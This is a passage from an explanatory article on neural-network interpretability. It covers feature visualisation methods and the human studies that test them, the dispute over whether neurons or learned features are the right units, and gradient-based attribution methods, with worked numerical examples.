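For hidden units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by an estimate of how relevant it is to the unit being studied. Grass should therefore have little influence on the picture for a beak detector, even if it appears behind most of the birds in the reference photographs.

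Görgün and colleagues also gave the class images to CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. The table shows the percentage of images for which CLIP ranked the correct class first.

| Network visualised | Real photographs | Standard Fourier method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.6 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 65.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 |
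| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 |

VITAL's pictures are much more recognisable, but that doesn't necessarily make them better explanations of the network. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than real photographs, which can't mean that they depict the classes more accurately than the photographs do. VITAL also starts from photographs of the class, so some of the resemblance comes from them. If a classifier identifies fish by the fingers of the people holding them, a clear picture of a fish is a worse explanation than even an ugly picture of fingers, because it leaves out what the classifier responds to.

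Results from a study with 58 participants are more reassuring about hidden units. Participants rated VITAL's images of these units as closer to the photographs that activate them than MACO's images. They also described class images in their own words, without knowing the class, and their descriptions of VITAL's images were much closer to the right answer. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. For a hidden unit, VITAL takes two to three minutes.

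*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) argues that looking for a single best image is a mistake. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence contains about 40 tails. Similarly, the image with the highest score may be unlike almost all the images that activate a unit. The paper also criticises collections of top examples that depend on a cut-off. Strong activations are rare, so most of the selected images lie just above the cut-off, and moving it slightly can replace many of them.

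They look instead for a whole distribution of images, q. It should stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p, while reaching a required average activation. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and the solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βa(x))

where a larger β gives more weight to strong activations. Suppose that 90 per cent of photographs contain no ear and give an activation of 0, 9 per cent show part of an ear and give 2, and 1 per cent are close-ups and give 4. With β = 1, the share without an ear falls to 43 per cent and the share of close-ups rises to 26 per cent. Images with partly visible ears make up the rest, whereas a list of top examples might leave them out. To draw images from q, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture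 in many small steps, and push the picture towards higher activation at each step.

The new method was tested on 100 features of DINOv3, a large image model. The features came from a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates a layer's computation using a few active features at a time. All the methods compared were adjusted to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models then rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they conveyed a shared idea, without being told which method had produced them. The average human rating was 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO, and 1.95 for a method that steers an image generator through text prompts.

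This was a pilot study, and the raters judged whether the images had a clear theme, not whether that theme predicted the feature's activation on new photographs. A diffusion model is also a learned image prior, so the earlier objection to such priors applies here too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network being studied. Their method is also slower than direct optimisation and needs more memory.

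### The equivalent for text

With language models, researchers usually start by running a large body of real text through the model and recording the unit's activation at each token, which is a word or part of a word. They then collect the passages with the highest activations, highlight the tokens where those activations occurred, and try to work out what the passages have in common.

Optimising text is harder than optimising an image because words can't change gradually. A pixel can go from 120 to 121, and the gradient predicts fairly well how the unit's activation will change, but there is no word a hundredth of the way from "dog" to "wolf". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program could use the gradient to adjust those numbers. But the result would generally match no token, and the nearest real token might barely activate the unit.

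Alternatively, the program can use the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another:

change in a ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∂a/∂e

where e is the embedding. Replacing a token is a large jump, though, and the gradient is reliable only for small steps, so the program still has to run the model on every promising candidate. It can't try everything, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten. Even a successful search may produce gibberish, which is the textual version of static.

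Once researchers have a set of passages, however, text is in one respect easier to interpret than images. Zhou and colleagues note that matching a unit with a concept is harder in images because they lack the discrete pieces that text has.

Reading passages for thousands of units takes a long time, so in 2023 Bills and colleagues used a language model to do it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) summarises the procedure. GPT-4 received the five passages that activated a unit most strongly and wrote a description of the unit. Then, using only this description, GPT-4 predicted the unit's activations on five to ten new passages. The better the predictions matched the real activations, the higher the description scored.

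A description can score highly even if it misses some of what a unit responds to. For example, a unit might have activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2 on the words "The judge fined the bank". Given the description "fines and penalties", GPT-4 might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the two lists is 0.97, although the description leaves out the response to "bank". A stricter score is calculated by replacing the unit's real activations in the model with the predicted ones and measuring how much the output changes. A score of 1 means that the output did not change, and 0 means that it changed as much as it would if the unit's activation were replaced with its average.

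Other researchers soon adopted this kind of scoring for language models, and Oikarinen and Weng extended it to image models. They recommend using different models to write the description and to make the predictions, because a single model could make the same mistake about a concept both times, and the wrong description would still score well. They also replace the short label with a weighted list of up to ten concepts, such as "dog" and "pet". On the stricter score, their descriptions did more than three times as well as earlier ones. But these descriptions still cover only what activates the unit, not how it affects the output, and the two can differ, as they did for the unit that promotes the word "war".

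### Testing whether people can use the pictures

If a visualisation shows what a unit responds to, someone who has studied it should be able to predict the unit's behaviour on new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on channels from InceptionV1, using the standard 2017 visualisation method. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. In the first experiment, the ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images as references and 92 per cent with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

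A second experiment, with 23 participants, found the same pattern among experts and beginners. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to about 65 per cent with an optimised image and 73 per cent with a photograph, which is a reason for publications to show more than one. Participants did slightly better on hand-picked channels than on random ones, but the difference was not significant. This eases the worry that published visualisations look good only because researchers choose the clearest units.

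The test may have favoured photographs over optimised images, because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images, which is a fair answer for a classifier in ordinary use. The test was also easy with either method, since each pair contained one photograph that activated the channel very strongly and one that hardly activated it.

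Optimised images are supposed to isolate what causes a unit to activate. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knew, for example, that the unit responded to eyes and not to whole faces should have had an advantage.

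The 323 crowd workers were right about 67 per cent of the time with optimised images, 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds of reference image, and 60 per cent with none. Optimised images therefore gave people no measurable advantage over the other kinds, even though this task should have suited optimised images best. Always choosing the copy with the main object least covered, without using a reference image, gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The covered area was always a square of fixed size, which may have been too crude for some features.

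In 2023 Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses. The largest network had 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. With real photographs people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Real photographs beat optimised images in every network where the study compared them. (It left out optimised images for vision transformers, for lack of an accepted method.)

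These results do not support the conjecture that concepts become clearer as vision models improve, at least for individual units in networks of this size. The two networks trained on 400 million images were a partial exception. Their units were easier to interpret in later layers than in earlier ones, which suggests that larger training sets may help in some layers at the expense of others.

### Below the highest activations

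At first, participants in the 2023 study compared photographs from the two extremes of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two networks by replacing the most strongly activating photographs with ones near the 99th percentile, which still activated the unit more than almost all the others. Accuracy with real reference images fell sharply. With optimised images, which they tested on only one of the networks, it fell nearly to the level of guessing. Participants had learned much less about the unit's merely strong responses than about its most extreme ones.

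Most of a unit's influence comes from inputs other than those that activate it most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured the effect on the network's accuracy and error for 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect. The top tenth accounted for 31 per cent and the top half for 77 per cent. Each of those 100 photographs had, on average, more than seven times the effect of the average photograph, so it's reasonable to start with them, but they are too few to represent the channel's role.

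A unit's weaker responses can also be to something different from its strongest ones. One channel responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to animals resembling dogs. Anyone who looked only at the top examples would call it a snow detector and be puzzled when it affected how the network handled huskies indoors. Another channel responded to birds at all strengths, but the kind of bird varied with the strength, so it could accurately be labelled a bird detector but not a detector of one kind of bird.

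Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues investigated whether optimised images are reliable in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They call a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same visualisation but behave differently on relevant inputs. They showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while it behaves almost normally on photographs.

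The findings about unaltered networks matter more for everyday use. If an optimised image of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as a photograph of a cat does. The benchmark was how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class. The optimised images activated largely different units from the photographs.

A network is likely to process an optimised image somewhat differently from a photograph, because the optimised image has no ordinary background or lighting. The image can still show the right feature even if the network processes the rest of it strangely, but it is a poor substitute for a photograph when a researcher wants to know which earlier units help to recognise a cat.

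Geirhos and colleagues also proved that visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. For example, suppose two units both reach their maximum activation of 10 on the same drooping ear. One has an activation of zero on everything else, while the other has an activation of 6 on lampshades. Their optimised images are identical because optimisation finds only the input where a unit's activation peaks, not its activation on other inputs. To rule out a response to lampshades, a researcher would need to know more about the network beforehand or test the unit on other inputs.

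### When a visualisation is worth using

None of these critics concludes that visualisation is useless. The 82 per cent result is well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues call visualisation a useful tool and suggest designing networks whose structure makes it more reliable.

A second reply, which may well be true, is that the human studies tested an old method on single channels, and that the newer methods and learned features are better. Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test, in which VITAL did better than the other methods. To settle the matter, a study would have to compare how well the newer images and real photographs help people predict activations across a unit's whole range, and include Zimmermann and colleagues' harder questions.

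The better reason to keep optimising inputs is that, as in the invoice example, a collection of real examples can't show how a unit responds to something missing from the collection. The human studies couldn't measure this advantage, because their test images came from the same kind of data as their reference photographs. For units whose triggers are common, real examples should come first. Optimisation is worth the trouble when the concern is inputs that are rare in the collection or missing from it, provided someone then tests the resulting hypothesis on realistic inputs.

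Some warning signs apply to any label that rests on a visualisation:

- The picture changes substantially with the starting noise, the strength of the regulariser or the method.
- The optimised image activates the unit far more than any real input does, and the pattern in it is missing from the top real examples.
- A learned prior produced the image, and nobody has checked whether its details survive without that prior.
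- The label comes only from the strongest examples, with no sample from the middle of the unit's range.
- The same language model wrote the description and scored it, or the scoring used only passages that activate the unit strongly.
- Viewers agree on what the picture shows, but nobody has used the label to predict the unit's activation on new inputs.

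## Choosing which units to study

Before researchers can visualise a unit or measure its contribution, they have to decide what counts as a unit. Neurons are the obvious choice because a network is already divided into them. For several years, though, many researchers thought this division was a poor guide to what a network represents, and their standard example was one neuron in an image classifier. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped make that neuron famous argued that the field had misinterpreted it.

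### Why the choice comes first

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron A has an activation of 2 on photographs of dogs and 1 on photographs of cars, while neuron B has 1 on dogs and 2 on cars. The combination 2A − B gives 3 for a dog and 0 for a car, and 2B − A gives 0 for a dog and 3 for a car. The layer therefore separates dogs from cars perfectly, along directions that match neither neuron. A researcher who visualised the neurons one at a time would find that both are polysemantic and might wrongly conclude that the layer confuses dogs with cars.

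The choice of units also affects attribution. If the next layer computes its car score as 2B − A, then on a photograph of a dog, neuron B contributes +2 and neuron A contributes −2. Someone studying neurons would report two sizeable contributions to "car" that cancel, while someone studying directions would report that the layer contributed nothing. Both reports are correct, but only the second is much use for explaining the result.

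In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) treated finding the right components as the first step in understanding a network, and judged that neurons were the wrong ones. The main choices of unit rest on different assumptions.

| Unit | What it assumes | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | The network's own parts have separate meanings | No extra training, but there are very many neurons to describe | Features spread over several neurons |
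| Direction | A feature is a fixed weighted combination of neurons | Labelled examples, or another way to pick the direction | Features that nobody thought to look for |
| Group of neurons | Neurons that are active together belong together | Collecting and sorting many activations | The separate role of each member |
| Learned feature | Only a few features are active at once | Training and checking a second network | Anything the second network fails to reproduce |

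Matrix factorisation can find groups of neurons by breaking a layer's activations into a few recurring patterns. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes another method, which collects hundreds of thousands of examples of neurons acting together and visualises the combinations. An atlas for frying pans and woks showed that the network associated woks with noodles, and adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan made the network misclassify it 45 per cent of the time. An atlas can therefore suggest an unexpected hypothesis without anyone choosing a unit first.

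A feature may also span several directions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, on a vision model that represented rabbits in a space of a few dimensions, with the ears in one part and the face in another. A researcher who studied only one direction in that space would see only part of how the model represents rabbits.

### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

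The textbook example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55, channel 55 in the mixed4e layer of InceptionV1. *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The paper considered whether these shared some subtle property and concluded that they didn't, because the optimised images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular introduction to the subject, used the neuron to explain why researchers can't simply look for the one that means "dog".

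Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit that seemed to show how such mixtures arise. A clean car detector in one layer was connected to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They suggested that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons to save space, and called this superposition.

### How superposition would work

A layer with two neurons can hold only two features at right angles to each other, but it can hold more if the features overlap slightly. In 2022, researchers trained toy networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when features often occurred together, but kept all five when each was rare, arranging them like the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbouring features 72 degrees apart.

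Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1. The network recovers each feature by measuring how far the two numbers extend in that feature's direction. This gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the two on the far side. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, this leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the other four, so the network has stored five features in two numbers without confusing them.

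The scheme fails if features 1 and 3 occur together. Each then reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the subtraction reduces to zero. Feature 2 lies between them and reads 0.31 + 0.31, which leaves 0.31 after the subtraction. The output therefore shows only feature 2, which was absent from the input. Superposition is worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. In a layer with thousands of neurons, far more directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the layer can represent many more features than it has neurons.

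Both neurons in this example take part in several features and would look polysemantic. It is less reliable to infer from polysemantic neurons that a network has run out of space and is using superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two ideas. In the layer with neurons A and B, for example, both neurons are polysemantic even though the layer has only two features and ample room for them.

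### Learning the features with a second network

If superposition is common, researchers need a way to recover the hidden directions. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x, converts them into a longer list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to minimise

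‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalises it for using features. The directions have to keep a fixed length, or training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the feature strengths smaller.

The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. When only feature 2 is present, an autoencoder could rebuild the two numbers exactly either by setting feature 2 to 1 or by setting features 1 and 3 to 1.62 each. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so training favours the first, which is the right answer. But the penalty also distorts the result. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder sets each isolated feature 0.05 below its true strength, and sets any feature weaker than 0.05 to zero.

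*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the early layers of the network that contains 4e:55. The curve detectors described in *Zoom In* left gaps between the orientations they covered. The autoencoder found more curve detectors that filled some of these gaps, and it split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. Listing individual neurons had therefore missed some features. This doesn't establish that the layer had too few neurons for its features, because a combination of two neighbouring curve neurons might also respond best to an orientation between theirs.

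Autoencoders were used mainly on language models, where their early promise has faded. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the disappointments of 2024 and 2025. Different teams extracted different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also be active on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no obvious connection to religion. Lie detectors and other tools based on learned features generally did no better than simpler methods. Autoencoders can even produce readable features from networks with random weights.

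An autoencoder can also score well overall while missing many of a model's features. Suppose that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is 2.0. Deleting a layer's activations raises it to 10, and replacing them with the autoencoder's version raises it to 2.4. The autoencoder has "recovered" 95 per cent of the loss, but an increase from 2.0 to 2.4 can mean that the model is much less capable. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that an autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

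### Splitting a neuron by its causes

PURE, a method Dreyer and colleagues published in 2024, starts with a single neuron and divides up its activity. For each of the images that activate the neuron most strongly, it uses attribution to estimate how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the activation. It then groups images with similar patterns of contributions and treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron.

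Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on two photographs. Lower units for fur and whiskers contribute 7 of the 8 points on the first photograph, while units for wheels and windows contribute 7 on the second. PURE would put the photographs in different groups because different lower units contributed most of the activation. In tests on ResNet image classifiers, this way of grouping images separated a neuron's meanings better than grouping them by their activations alone.

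PURE can split a neuron without determining whether its meanings are related, and a clustering program set to find two groups will usually return two. But the pattern of contributions gives some evidence of whether the meanings are related. If photographs of cats and cars activate 4e:55 through the same lower units, the neuron is probably responding to something they share.

### A V shape

Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire on 15 October 2026, that the images do share something, a V shape. Looking again at the familiar grid, he noticed it in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corners of pool tables, V-shaped flames and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's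 shell, and that round shapes lower its activation.

The flames and pool tables are good evidence for the V, because someone who believed in a "cat or car" neuron would not have predicted them, but they don't rule out that whiskers matter too. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the underlying feature they share. The two readings are therefore closer than the headlines suggested. A researcher could test between them by showing the network bare V shapes, then cats and cars posed so that no V is visible. If the V accounts for most of the activation, the bare shapes should activate the neuron nearly as much as a cat does.

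Cammarata also withdraws his reading of the car circuit. If the network had stored "car" across the dog neurons, some later unit should recover it from that combination of neurons, and he found none that did. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses during training that are related to its existing ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final set of uses looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't followed the neuron through training. If superposition were the explanation, a network with less room should combine more unrelated things. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with a modernised architecture at sizes spanning a factor of 300, and reports that the smaller versions had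 broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. In the retrained network of the original size, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network. This shows that an image network of this size can work without unreadable neurons, but it is less direct evidence about what the original network's neurons were doing.

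### Counting readable neurons

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. Neurons in many current language models multiply two numbers together, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two signs can occur on quite different text. A neuron with one job when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each, so the share of neurons with a single job could be much lower than the share of poles.

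Hindustan Times reports an estimate that about 70 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, have one main meaning. The estimate comes from a random sample of 500 neurons, which gives a sampling error of about 4 percentage points, so most of the uncertainty comes from judging what counts as one meaning.

The 90 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons that Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, because both the model and the measure are different. The 1.7 per cent refers to the 5,203 neurons for which a short explanation by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variation in activation. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if its description is too vague to predict how active it will be on each word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the new work important but makes the same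 point about the comparison.

Other ways of counting a neuron's functions give different answers. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language models to break down the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and group them by meaning. It found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It might separate a word's uses to express cause from its uses as a preposition, while Cammarata might count both as offshoots of one function.

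According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, this looseness is one of Neel Nanda's main objections. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he doesn't think the work significantly changes the outlook for interpretability. He has a point, since an ingenious observer can find something in common between almost any two things. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on where the thresholds are set, and he thinks the reason meanings share a neuron matters more than the count.

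Some of his examples pass a stricter check. One neuron in a large language model responded mainly to "pr", but also to web addresses encoded in Base64 and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". This is better evidence than a theme that someone invents after seeing the whole list, because the decoded addresses could easily have contained something else.

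### From readable neurons to a working description

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". The method resembles PURE but uses a neuron's effects as well as its causes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

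They also tested descriptions written by AI agents. A second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time. This comparison is easy, much like those in the early human studies that used only the extremes. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. So the descriptions capture much of what neurons do when strongly active. Weak activations mattered little on average, as removing the weakest 92.2 per cent in the expert sub-networks raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

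An average can hide a rare but important case. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they describe one that usually responds to Colorado but in rare cases responds to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would pass nearly every test on ordinary text.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that networks are interpretable, but outside work partly supports its view. In January 2026, before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in passages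 about the Gospel writer, but also in passages about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Its inputs make it seem to do two unrelated jobs, but its effect on the output is the same in both. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

The number of parts is a separate difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a first post by a little-known group, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3 per cent of those 286,000 had no explanation, more than 8,000 unexplained neurons would contribute to every token. The group also found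 that the 92.2 per cent figure depends on leaving out one sub-network that is always active. When that sub-network is included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent.

Nanda also objects that labelling neurons individually can miss what they do in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when active together with one for socks, and accurate labels for both wouldn't reveal the plan. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). That could be true even if most neurons are readable, just as someone can know most of the words in a language and still be unable to follow an argument in it.

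### Matching the unit to the question

For a first look at a language model, neurons now seem a better choice than they did in 2023. Studying them doesn't require a second network, whose units might reflect that network rather than the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods and generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than neurons did. A researcher who already knows what to look for, and has examples of it, should therefore probably use a direction learned from those examples.

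Studying learned features makes more sense where there are no neurons, as in a language model's residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. There is less reason to expect any one number in that list to have its own meaning. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need different tools there from the ones they use on neurons. Groups and multi-dimensional spaces suit objects whose parts and positions vary together, such as the rabbit.

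The dispute over neurons will continue as long as each side counts meanings in its own way. A fairer test would fix the length of the descriptions in advance and measure how well they predict activations and effects on new text, over the whole range of activation. It would compare randomly chosen neurons, learned features and random directions in the same model. If neurons did as well as learned features, there would be little reason to train a second network to replace them. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study of the 90 per cent claim. The best evidence for superposition would be the circuit that Cammarata couldn't find, in which a feature spreads across unrelated neurons, a later unit recovers it, and blocking that combination changes the model's answer.

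## Measuring what a unit contributes to a result

Once researchers have chosen their units, they can measure how much each one contributed to a particular output. Several methods do this, and their results can differ even in whether a contribution was positive or negative. Some of the difference comes from flaws in the methods, but much of it arises because the methods measure different things.

### What an attribution compares

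A researcher has to choose which units' contributions to measure (pixels, neurons, channels or learned features, for example), which result to explain, and which baseline to compare the present situation with. Different choices can give correct answers with opposite signs, as the invented dog classifier in the first section shows. Its floppy-ear unit had an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the Labrador logit, so it contributed +1 to that logit compared with an activation of zero. To explain why the classifier preferred Labrador to beagle, the researcher measures the unit's contribution to the difference between the two logits. The unit's weight to the beagle logit was 0.8, so with the same baseline this contribution is 2 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.6. If the unit's average activation on photographs of dogs is 3, then compared with a typical dog it contributed (2 − 3) × 0.5 = −0.5 to the Labrador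 logit.

Those calculations were easy because the unit feeds the logits directly. When ReLUs lie between the unit and the logits, researchers need a rule for dividing the credit.

### Gradient times input

The simplest rule is the one already used for the floppy-ear unit. Applied to an input instead of a hidden unit, it is

attribution to xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ

One backward pass gives all the gradients, so the method takes very little compute. It assumes that the gradient would stay the same as the input fell to zero, the implicit baseline.

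This assumption fails even in a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

Feature visualisation is easy here. The preferred input of h₁ is (1, 1), with both inputs fully on, and the preferred input of h₂ is (1, 0), with only the first on.

At the input (1, 0.2), h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 0.8, so y = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. Both hidden units are active, so near this point the network computes

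y = 3(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 5x₂ − 3

The gradients are 1 and 5, so gradient times input gives 1 × 1 = +1 for x₁ and 5 × 0.2 = +1 for x₂. Both contributions are positive although the output is negative. They add up to 2 because the method doesn't assign the constant −3 to either input.

The gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

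### Integrated gradients

Their solution was to average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, averages the results and multiplies by each input's change from the baseline. The usual baseline is a black picture for images and an all-zero embedding for text, although no real word has that embedding.

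In the small network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.2) passes through the points (α, 0.2α). Unit h₂ is active throughout, but h₁ is active only in the last sixth of the line, where 1.2α exceeds 1.

| Part of the line | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First five-sixths, only h₂ active | −2 | +2 |
| Last sixth, both active | +1 | +5 |
| Average | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| **Average × change in input** | **−1.5** | **+0.5** |

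The attribution to x₁ is +1 with the first method and −1.5 with this one. The signs differ because gradient times input uses only the gradient at the end of the line.

Neither sign is obviously right, because each matches a different change in x₁. Reducing x₁ slightly, from 1 to 0.9, lowers y from −1 to −1.1, as the positive sign suggests, but reducing it all the way to 0 raises y to 0, as the negative sign suggests. Someone who relied on the −1.5 and reduced x₁ a little to raise y would lower it instead.

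The two integrated gradients add up to −1, which is exactly how much y changes between the baseline and the input. This property is called completeness:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … = F(x) − F(x′)

It also provides a check on the calculation. With 20 points on the line, the small network's attributions are −1.4 and +0.52, which total −0.88. With 100 points, the total is −0.988. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

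Completeness is one of several axioms, or properties that an attribution method arguably ought to have. The others are:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input differs from the baseline in only one place and the output differs too, that place gets a non-zero attribution. Gradients fail this, as the flat function above shows.
- **Dummy.** An input that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they are built.
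- **Linearity.** If a third network's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values both in the input and in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they couldn't think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. They cite a proof that only methods that follow paths from the baseline to the input satisfy the dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness axioms. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry.

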